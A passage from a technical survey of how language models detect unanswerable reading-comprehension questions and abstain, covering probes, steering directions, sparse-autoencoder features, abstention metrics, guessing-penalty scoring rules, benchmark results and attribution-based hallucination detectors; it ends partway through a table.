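| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 16.4% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% | 99.6% | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% | 28.2% | 95.8% | 29.3% |

With its original threshold, the SQuAD direction detected almost every unanswerable MuSiQue question, but it also flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones as unanswerable. After calibration it classified about 77% of each kind correctly, so the direction did separate the two. Calibration did not always help, as the last row shows, but on average calibrated directions came within 2.6% of directions derived from the test dataset.

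The uncalibrated direction had a higher F1 score than the classifier on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, by 1.8% to 11.9% on average, but a lower one on MuSiQue, by 8.4% to 12.2%. This score weights answerable and unanswerable questions equally. After calibration, the direction did significantly better than the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers between datasets for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. The calibrated comparison favours the direction, because its threshold was adjusted with labelled examples from the new dataset and the classifier's apparently was not.

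### Steering the model along the direction

Adding the direction v* to a hidden state h also changes how often the model abstains. Lavi and colleagues replaced h with h + α v*/‖v*‖ and varied α from −2 to 2. The models abstained in 96% of cases on average at α = 2, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell to 19.4% at α = −2.

The direction clearly affects abstention. But the 96% abstention rate combines 96.8% on unanswerable questions with 95.2% on answerable ones, so steering at this strength makes a model decline almost every question without making it better at telling the two kinds apart.

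Steering worked partly because the researchers selected the direction that most increased the probability of "unanswerable". A direction that merely triggered that word would do well on this test, but it would not necessarily separate answerable from unanswerable questions in unaltered hidden states, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so on new datasets. The classification and steering results are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

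At α = −2, the models still abstained far more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones (2.0%), so the chosen direction probably does not contain everything the hidden states encode about a missing answer.

### The direction's mistakes and misleading tokens

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions by hand, 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable from each of SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. Some of these mistakes are relevant to whether the signal reflects the presence of a suitable phrase or whether the passage supports that phrase.

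| Reason for the error | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 21 | 32 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| The answer was present but not in the context of the question | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Grammar made the question unclear | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage needed its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The label was wrong in 26% of the errors. For example, a question about where the ileum is located in the body was labeled unanswerable, even though the answer, the last part of the small intestine, is in the passage. The errors are only those examples on which the direction and the label disagreed, so wrong labels are probably much less common in the datasets as a whole.

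In 24% of the errors on answerable questions (12 of 50), the passage contained the answer but did not clearly present it in the context the question asked about. For example, one question asks for the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives. The passage names the Speaker, the majority and minority leaders and the two whips, but only as people who receive special office suites. The question is labeled answerable, but the direction classified it as unanswerable.

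These cases resemble the passages in which Abdumalikov and colleagues mentioned Jack Gleeson without connecting him to King Joffrey. Like misleading tokens, the words fit the question without clear support from the surrounding text, but they did not produce a score on the answerable side. This is slight evidence that the signal depends on more than the presence of a suitable phrase, since it comes from only 12 cases selected from the direction's errors.

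The 32 unanswerable questions on which the direction itself failed may show the opposite. Twenty of them came from SQuAD 2.0, and the tempting wrong answers in its passages may have made these questions look answerable. The error analysis did not test this, but attribution methods could. Because the score φ is a single number computed from the text, integrated gradients or token removal could show which words lower it. If misleading tokens weaken the answerability signal, replacing them should raise φ.

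### Sparse-autoencoder features

Probes and directions both depend on labelled examples, so they may combine several unrelated cues that happen to predict the label. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

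Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for an answerability feature in Gemma 2. They used existing sparse autoencoders for layers 20 and 31, each with about 131,000 features. Using 2,000 SQuAD examples, they fitted a separate linear function for each feature to predict the answerability label from the feature's activation at the last token. They tested the most predictive features on other datasets and compared them with linear probes on the full hidden states.

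On SQuAD itself, the best features at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. Results on other data were mixed:

- On IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD, a few of the top features matched the linear probe.
- On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, the features did badly.
- On equations with or without an undefined variable, several features and the linear probe did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20.
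- On questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, some features did well at layer 31 but the linear probe did badly. At layer 20 nearly everything failed.

The celebrity test is a poor measure of whether a passage contains an answer. The only information in its short article is that the person is a great actor. The dataset labels the question about Gerard Butler's age answerable because the model may have learned his age in training, but by the definition used here, the questions it labels answerable are as unanswerable as the rest. A signal that tracked only whether the passage contains the answer should therefore fail to separate the two groups. The failure on BoolQ is more informative because those questions are about the passage.

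When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they always found a feature with more than 80% accuracy, but the features that worked for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at layer 20 were not the ones found with SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may have split a broad concept into narrower ones. The model may instead have no single representation of answerability.

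Ten linear probes, each trained on a different sample of SQuAD, varied widely in their accuracy on other datasets. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so the variation came from the choice of training examples.

### Surface features or a missing answer

These failures support the objection that probes detect surface features of a dataset. A probe could detect the negations and antonyms in SQuAD 2.0, or a poorer fit of the substituted paragraphs in Natural Questions and MuSiQue, without detecting that an answer is missing.

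Slobodkin and colleagues' comparison with the first layer does not rule out that the wording of the question and passage reveals the label. A probe on that layer scored no higher than 48.4, but the first layer represents each token separately from the words around it, so the low score shows only that the first token of the reply does not reveal the label.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and included a stronger control, a classifier that uses only the input's word counts. In their version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a similar passage that does not, so the question's wording cannot reveal whether it is answerable. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.48, about chance (0.5).

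Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 separated answerable from unanswerable MuSiQue questions, and probes trained on MuSiQue did the same for SQuAD 2.0. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.90 across the six models and both directions of transfer. The unanswerable questions in the two datasets were constructed differently, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain why the probes work on both.

Probes transfer less reliably to other kinds of unanswerable question. Between SQuAD 2.0 and mathematics problems with missing information, the AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model, the layer and which of the two datasets the probe was trained on. Values below 0.5 mean that the probe tended to rank the questions in the wrong order. Lavi and colleagues reported that their calibrated directions also worked on SelfAware, a set of questions that are unanswerable for reasons such as subjectivity,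 with F1 scores of 71.3 to 78.7. But Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that a word-count control alone reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on that dataset. On CREPE, where false premises make questions unanswerable and surface cues are weaker, the directions' F1 scores were only 59.1 to 61.9.

The evidence is therefore strongest for questions whose passage lacks the answer, where it suggests that probes are not relying on simple word patterns. A probe could still be using a subtler shortcut by measuring how closely the passage relates to the question, as the T5 models trained on random passages seem to have done. This shortcut might transfer between datasets because a substituted paragraph is often less related to the question than the original. It should work less well on the hard negatives in SQuAD 2.0.

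Interventions do not rule out this shortcut either, since a model could abstain because a passage seems unrelated. A sharper test would apply a fixed direction to pairs of questions that differ by a single word and are about the same passage, such as which style came before Early Gothic and which came after. Since the passage and its topic stay the same, φ should rise only if the signal reflects the relation the question asks about.

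### Detected but not acted on

Research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, shows how such a signal can fail to reach the output. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. Although prompted to reply "I don't know" to such problems, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of those in a standard test. Otherwise, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

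The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained correctly in more than half of the cases that had reached the length limit and in a notable share of the cases with invented information. They could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this result is less informative because the request told them that the problem was unanswerable. Probes on the hidden states became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

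When the models failed to abstain, they had less confidence in "I don't know" at the interruptions, and gave that reply less often, than when they eventually abstained. This fits Slobodkin and colleagues' plots, where false answers have an in-between position. Both findings suggest that the signal of a missing answer varies in strength and has to outweigh a tendency to answer, so it can be present but too weak to make a model abstain.

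For extractive questions, a researcher could measure how often this happens by computing φ separately for false answers, correct answers and correct abstentions. False answers that score like correct ones would be cases where the model failed to detect that the answer was missing. Those that score like abstentions would be cases where the model detected this and answered anyway.

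## How abstention is measured

A test of abstention has to count both the questions a model answers when the passage doesn't contain the answer and the questions it declines when the passage does. Either count means little alone, because a model can bring the first to zero by always declining and the second to zero by never declining.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, which is also its accuracy on those questions. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions is the share that the model answers correctly, so wrong answers and over-abstention both lower it.

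Two further measures do not depend on why the model abstained. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error.

In an invented example, a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. Model A always answers and gets 45 right. Model B declines 40 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones, and gets 38 of the other 40 answerable ones right. Model C declines all 100 questions.

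| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 90% | 76% | 0% |
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions (abstention recall) | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 80% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 55% | 24% | undefined |

Model B gives 50 answers. Two are wrong answers to answerable questions and ten are answers to unanswerable ones, so 12 of the 50 are errors and its selective risk is 24%.

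C has higher overall accuracy than A, although C never answers anything. The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 questions were answerable and the models behaved the same way, A would score 81%, B about 76% and C 10%. A beats B whenever fewer than about 15% of the questions are unanswerable. Precision changes with the mix too. With 90 answerable questions, B would decline 18 of them and 8 of the unanswerable ones, so its precision would fall from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on each kind of question would stay the same, which is a good reason to report accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

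Some papers combine abstention precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. B scores 80 and C scores 66.7, so on an evenly split test, only an F1 above 66.7 is evidence of skill. This F1 differs from the word-overlap F1 used to grade answers on SQuAD.

### The trade-off between coverage and risk

If a model scores each of its answers, for example by the margin between its best span and the null answer, changing the score threshold for answering changes its coverage. A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports the area under this curve, where lower is better, so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold.

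Suppose Model A had such a score. A perfect score would rank the model's 45 right answers above all the others, so its risk would stay at zero up to 45% coverage, then rise to 10% at 50% coverage and 55% at full coverage. A score with no information would leave the risk at about 55% at every coverage level. Model B's risk at 50% coverage is 24%, which is between the 10% and 55% that these two scores would give Model A.

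Comparisons are fairest at equal coverage, because a model that declines more questions often answers easier ones. If half of the test questions are unanswerable, the risk at full coverage is at least 50%, however well the model does on the answerable ones.

Results from *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with questions about satellite images, show the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the others. GPT-6 Sol abstained in only 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the others. Across all runs, Sol was right in about 72% and wrong in about 20%, while Astra was right in 41% and wrong in less than 1%. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does.

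### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests do not penalise wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so optimising models for such tests tends to make them guess.

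Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. The argument also applies to models that retrieve documents, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails to produce a confident answer. In the invented example, a test that gave no credit for abstaining would award A 45 points and B 38, although A made 55 errors and B made 12.

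Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 2. A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

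The three invented models would score as follows if they behaved the same way at every threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −10 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −120 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −450 | −70 | 0 |

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model outscores one that always abstains if and only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold. That accuracy is 45% for A and 76% for B. The paper recommends reporting scores over a range of thresholds to show how heavily errors can be penalized before a model is no longer worth consulting.

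The argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing because abstention earns no credit applies only partly to SQuAD 2.0, where a null answer earns full marks on an unanswerable question. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct and u the probability that the passage lacks the answer. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns u, so answering scores higher when p is greater than u. A model with p = 0.45 and u = 0.40 should answer, even though it will probably be wrong. SQuAD 2.0 therefore rewards guessing in some cases but not all, so grading that gives abstention no credit cannot fully explain the false answers of models trained and tested on this dataset.

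### Objections to stated thresholds

One objection is that models may not follow the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon summarises their test of four leading models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

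Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions without passages. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions. A high abstention rate may therefore be a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

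These findings make the new scoring rule a poor measure of current models' knowledge, because a low score could mean either that a model had no usable estimate of its confidence or that it had one but did not apply the threshold. They don't refute the argument about incentives, since Kalai and colleagues want developers to optimise models for the rule and left open whether existing models would follow it.

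There is some evidence for both explanations. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six laboratories' models, and in 72% of them the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A threshold of 0.75 would not have stopped those answers even if the models had applied it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for errors rose. Their confidence also remained about as useful for ranking answers, so the failure to abstain was not caused by a worse confidence signal. The two findings are compatible because a model's confidence can be too high overall and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

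Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that the thresholds may have to be somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes and that harm differs between uses. They also acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally serious and has no category for a partly hedged answer.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together a much broader test from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts. They grouped the datasets into six scenarios in which a model should abstain:

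- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Only the scenario with a missing detail resembles extractive question answering, and only three of its datasets supply a passage in the usual sense. These are SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER, which has questions about full computer science papers. Others supply a list of a species' properties, or a mathematics problem without the facts needed to solve it. Kirichenko and colleagues left out the version of Natural Questions that Slobodkin and colleagues had used, because many of its questions were answerable without the context.

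A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply was an abstention. On a sample of replies, it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time and found 83% of the abstentions. Its prompt included a label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. The label could have biased the judge towards agreeing with it, which would make models look better at abstaining than they were.

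The table gives averages over all the datasets for some of the 20 models. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason step by step before answering, and s1.1 is a similar version of Qwen2.5 32B.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
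| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Model size made almost no difference to abstention recall among the Llama models. Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 points in one pair of models and 28 in the other, even as accuracy rose. The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

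The judge's errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop, but it comes from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's o1 also reasons before answering, and its recall was close to that of the ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced abstention in the Tülu 3 models, but on average it lowered recall by only one or two points.

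Abstention precision was close to 100% for most datasets, so over-abstention was rare. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. So a model gets no credit for declining an answerable question that it would probably get wrong.

### Results for recent models

The test closest to the extractive setting uses SQuAD 2.0. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave five models the same prompt and 10,000 questions from the development set, 5,010 of them unanswerable. The models had no task-specific training and had to return either an answer or an empty list. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

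| Model | Overall exact match | False-answer rate | Answerable questions declined | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 11.3% | 3.4% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4% | 28.9% | 2.4% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3% | 39.8% | 2.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 51.1% | 2.1% | 95.8% |

All five models have nearly the same precision, although their false-answer rates range from 8.5% to 51.1%. Gemini has the highest overall score but gave 138 more false answers than Claude. The smaller Llama model gave far more false answers than the larger one, so AbstentionBench's finding about scale may not hold for SQuAD 2.0. However, the two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

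Another test supplies a passage but removes the answer from a list of options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pooled the answers to groups of questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and removed two of every five answers. The false-answer rate ranged from 17% to 100% across eleven models. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by 0.3 points in accuracy but by 42 points in false-answer rate. Adding a "none" option lowered the range to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models then declined more answerable questions. This test is further from the extractive setting because the passage still contains the answer, so a model has to reject the listed options rather than recognise that the passage lacks an answer.

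Results for the newest models come from tests even less like extractive question answering. *EarthRecord* has models use tools to examine satellite images, so its results are little evidence of how they abstain when reading a passage. It includes 12 questions with insufficient evidence, which each model attempted three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. A model with good recall can still over-abstain heavily. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 image-recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

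An over-abstention loses a useful answer only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly, so a count of over-abstentions doesn't measure the harm they do. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measured this harm with 13 models in a setting close to extractive question answering. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The models' earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered, so most of the new abstentions replaced good answers.

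### Threats to validity

Wrong labels are a serious problem when measuring the best models on SQuAD 2.0. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, gpt-6-luna, judge whether each answer counted as false was complete and supported by the passage, without showing it the label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 such answers and 517 of Gemini's 564. If those judgments were right, both models' actual false-answer rates were below 1%.

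No person checked these judgements. Some of the labels are certainly wrong, as Lavi and colleagues also found when they inspected errors by hand. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of the labels in their sample were wrong, and at that rate about 350 of the 5,010 questions here would be mislabelled. The judge accepted considerably more of Gemini's answers than that. More labels could be wrong than this rate suggests, but the judge may also have wrongly accepted some of the phrases that misled the models. Testing it on the wrong answers that crowdworkers highlighted in SQuAD 2.0 would show how often it makes this mistake.

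If about 7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reader would appear to have a false-answer rate of about 7%, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. Llama 3.3 70B reached 5.4% after fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0, but it may have learned how the dataset tends to label doubtful questions.

Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, also depends on the grading method. By exact match, 25% of the answers Claude gave were errors, but many of these differed from the reference only in wording. If every answer the judge accepted were counted as correct, the selective risk would fall to 1.6%. The true figure is probably between the two.

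A model may answer correctly from memory when the passage lacks the answer, and a grader who checks only the facts will count this as a success. Running the test without passages shows how much a model can answer without them. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, models without the passage lost about half of their accuracy on QuALITY and 43% of it on RACE, an older reading test. Both tests were multiple-choice, so part of the remaining accuracy came from guessing.

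A test can also use facts that are newer than the model. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that retrieve documents, takes its unanswerable questions from web pages written after a cut-off date. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on them, although its published training cut-off is earlier than any of the pages. This suggests roughly how much a model can score by inference or lucky guessing. No model with an unpublished training cut-off scored higher, so there was no sign that any of them had learned the pages.

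Hedged replies are hard to classify because a model can express doubt and still give an answer. A rule that looks for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence will miss many abstentions. In Moon's test, 12.7% of replies to the ordinary prompt declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained but did not say so in the first sentence. AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention can include a partial answer with caveats. The same reply could therefore count as an abstention in one study and a false answer in another.

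Models can also decline by rejecting the question's premise. In *DeclineCraft*, such replies made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% after a single search. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a judge to classify whether the model answered, called the question unanswerable for lack of information, or abstained in some other way. Separating the two kinds of abstention is useful for extractive question answering, where "the passage does not say" is a more specific claim than "I am not sure".

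Finally, a test can be too easy if it pairs unanswerable questions with off-topic passages. Abdumalikov and colleagues' T5-XL model, trained on random passages, would have looked almost perfect on such a test, although it hardly ever abstained when the passage was on topic but lacked the answer. Abstention recall on these hard negatives is therefore more informative, and a test that includes both kinds of passage should report recall separately for each.

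## Using attribution to decide whether to answer

Systems usually rank answers by the model's confidence, which can be high even when an answer is false. Attribution might provide a better score if false answers have a different pattern of token weights from correct ones. Fast Forward Labs hinted at this in 2020 when it noticed low gradients for null answers, and later experiments have tested versions of the idea on thousands of answers. Nearly all of those experiments used passages that contained the necessary information, so there is little evidence on whether the idea works when the passage lacks the answer.

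### From token weights to a decision

An attribution method first scores the tokens for the model's proposed answer. A program then adds up the scores within groups of tokens, such as the question words, the answer span and the words that state the relation asked about. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses these sums to predict the probability that the proposed answer is wrong. If that probability is above a threshold, the system abstains.

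To help decide whether to answer, attribution scores only have to differ consistently between right and wrong answers. They don't have to be faithful, so the disputes over faithfulness matter less here than when someone wants to explain an answer.

In the invented example, "after" contributed only −0.2 to the score of "Norman". A classifier could learn to abstain when the relation word has such a small weight. But suppose the question had "before" instead, and "before" contributed 0.2. The weights would be almost the same, but "Norman" would now be correct. The classifier would probably decline both questions, avoiding a false answer to the first but over-abstaining on the second. The small weight shows that the model hardly used the relation, which makes its answer unreliable but not necessarily wrong.

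### Explanation features for question answering

Ye and Durrett (2021) tested this mechanism in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* Their base model was RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, and they assumed they could query it but not see its internals. They mainly used LIME, a removal method that masks random sets of tokens.

The 78 attribution features were the summed scores for the question, the answer and the rest of the passage, and for each of 25 word classes within those three parts. Relation words had no separate class, although "before" and "after" in the question would count as prepositions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on 500 examples from each new dataset to predict whether the base model was right. It also used the model's probabilities, the lengths of the passage and answer, and counts of the word classes.

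The table shows the average F1 of the answers given at different levels of coverage. This average is a counterpart of selective risk, but higher is better.

| Information used to rank answers | SQuAD with distractors | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Top five probabilities and lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Word-class counts added | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
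| LIME attributions added | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The last two rows show that the attributions themselves added about 6 points on the questions with Jia and Liang's distractors, but only 1 to 2 points on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, which has questions that need several steps of reasoning. When the system answered only the highest-ranked quarter of the distractor questions, its F1 was 92.3, compared with 72.4 when the questions were ranked by confidence alone.

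On the distractor questions, the most useful feature was the weight on proper nouns in the question. Distractors usually contain the wrong names, so a model that uses the names in the question is more likely to reject the distractors. This finding fits Mudrakarta and colleagues' example, in which a model that gave little weight to "Super" accepted a sentence about the "Champ Bowl". The finding is also the best evidence that attribution can help catch wrong extraction.

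However, the distractors all follow a similar pattern, and the classifier may have learned it. When Ye and Durrett trained the classifier on distractor questions and tested it on TriviaQA or HotpotQA, it did worse than plain confidence. When they swapped the training and test sets, it did slightly worse than confidence. Transfer improved when they included ordinary SQuAD questions in both training and testing. After training on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the classifier scored 90.9 on a mixture of ordinary and distractor questions, compared with 85.0 for confidence.

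Attribution takes a lot of compute because LIME ran the model on 2,048 masked copies of each question and passage. With access to the model's weights, further training may work better. Training RoBERTa further on the same 500 distractor examples, then ranking its answers by confidence, gave a score of 92.7. The same approach beat the attribution classifier on HotpotQA, but not on TriviaQA.

None of these three tests measured abstention when the passage lacks the answer. The closest experiment used QNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The classifier reached 74.0% accuracy with word-class counts, including counts of words shared by the question and sentence, and 75.0% with attributions added. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the base model had been trained for a different task and was right only about half the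 time, so its attributions may have contained little useful information.

*CATfOOD* (2023) extended the approach to attention and gradient scores, which require access to the model but take far fewer runs. It also gave the classifier information about the meaning of highly weighted words, because a total for all nouns does not show whether the highly weighted nouns are relevant.

### Measuring reliance on the passage

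Detectors for models that write their answers often measure something simpler, namely how much the reply depends on the supplied text. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) calculated a lookback ratio for each attention head and each new token:

lookback ratio = A(input) / [A(input) + A(reply)]

Here A(input) is the head's average attention to a token of the input, and A(reply) is its average attention to a token the model has already written. If a head's averages are 0.003 for input tokens and 0.001 for reply tokens, its ratio is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.001) = 0.75. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on these averages from all the heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training data were summaries and answers to Natural Questions that GPT-4o had checked for unsupported content.

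A lookback detector trained on summaries identified unsupported spans in answers with an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on answers reached 0.85 on summaries. Classifiers trained on hidden states transferred about equally well. These tests used spans that GPT-4o had already marked. With fixed windows of eight tokens, which is closer to real use, the lookback detector's AUROC fell to 0.66 in both directions, and that of the hidden-state classifiers fell below 0.60.

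The ratio is poorly suited to very short answers. When the model writes its first token, there is no earlier reply to attend to. *LEMON* (2026), which uses the same features, sets the average attention to the reply to zero for this token, so the ratio is always 1. If the whole reply is the single token "Norman", every head has a ratio of 1, whatever the model attended to in the passage.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) combined two measures in *ReDeEP*. The first is a context score for attention heads that copy information. It takes the 10% of passage tokens that a head attends to most and computes how similar their hidden states are to that of the token being written. The second is a knowledge score for the feed-forward layers, which Basu and colleagues linked to answers from memory. It measures how much each layer changes the probabilities of the possible next words. The detector adds up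 the scores with fitted weights:

hallucination score = α × knowledge scores − β × context scores

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores, on average, for truthful replies than for hallucinated ones. Adding noise to the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward layers reduced the probability of truthful replies much more than the same changes to other parts of the model did. The scores therefore seem to track something that affects the output.

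*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Ye and Durrett's design. It divided each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the passage, the reply so far and the feed-forward layers. It then averaged each source's contribution within 18 word classes, because names need support from the passage more than words such as "the" do. Decision trees predicted errors from the resulting 126 features.

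On RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries and answers in which people marked the unsupported content, *ReDeEP* had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for Llama-2-13B. *TPA* had 0.79 and 0.87. But one of *TPA*'s most useful features, a large contribution from the final normalisation layer to numerals, was a sign of hallucination in the smaller model and of truthfulness in the larger one. A classifier trained on one model may therefore misclassify replies from another. Extracting *TPA*'s features took about 20 seconds per reply.

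Some newer detectors require less access to the answering model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) gives the source, question and answer to a small open model and predicts errors from that model's attention and activations. This works for closed systems, but it shows how the small model processes the answer, not which words led the answering model to produce it.

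Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures reliance by removing the passage. The method calculates the probability of a fixed reply with and without the passage and takes the average difference per token:

gap = log p(reply | question, passage) − log p(reply | question)

A small gap suggests that the reply did not depend on the passage. On RAGTruth, the AUROC for detecting unsupported sentences ranged from 0.717 to 0.745 across the six scoring models.

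### False answers that depend on the passage

These measures mostly treat weak reliance on the passage as a sign of error. This makes sense for an invention such as "Decorated Gothic", but "Norman" comes straight from the passage. The following invented probabilities show what can happen when Bouke's gap is used, with each answer treated as a single token:

| Question | Answer | With passage | Without passage | Gap | Supported |
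|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came before Early Gothic? | "Norman" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | Yes |
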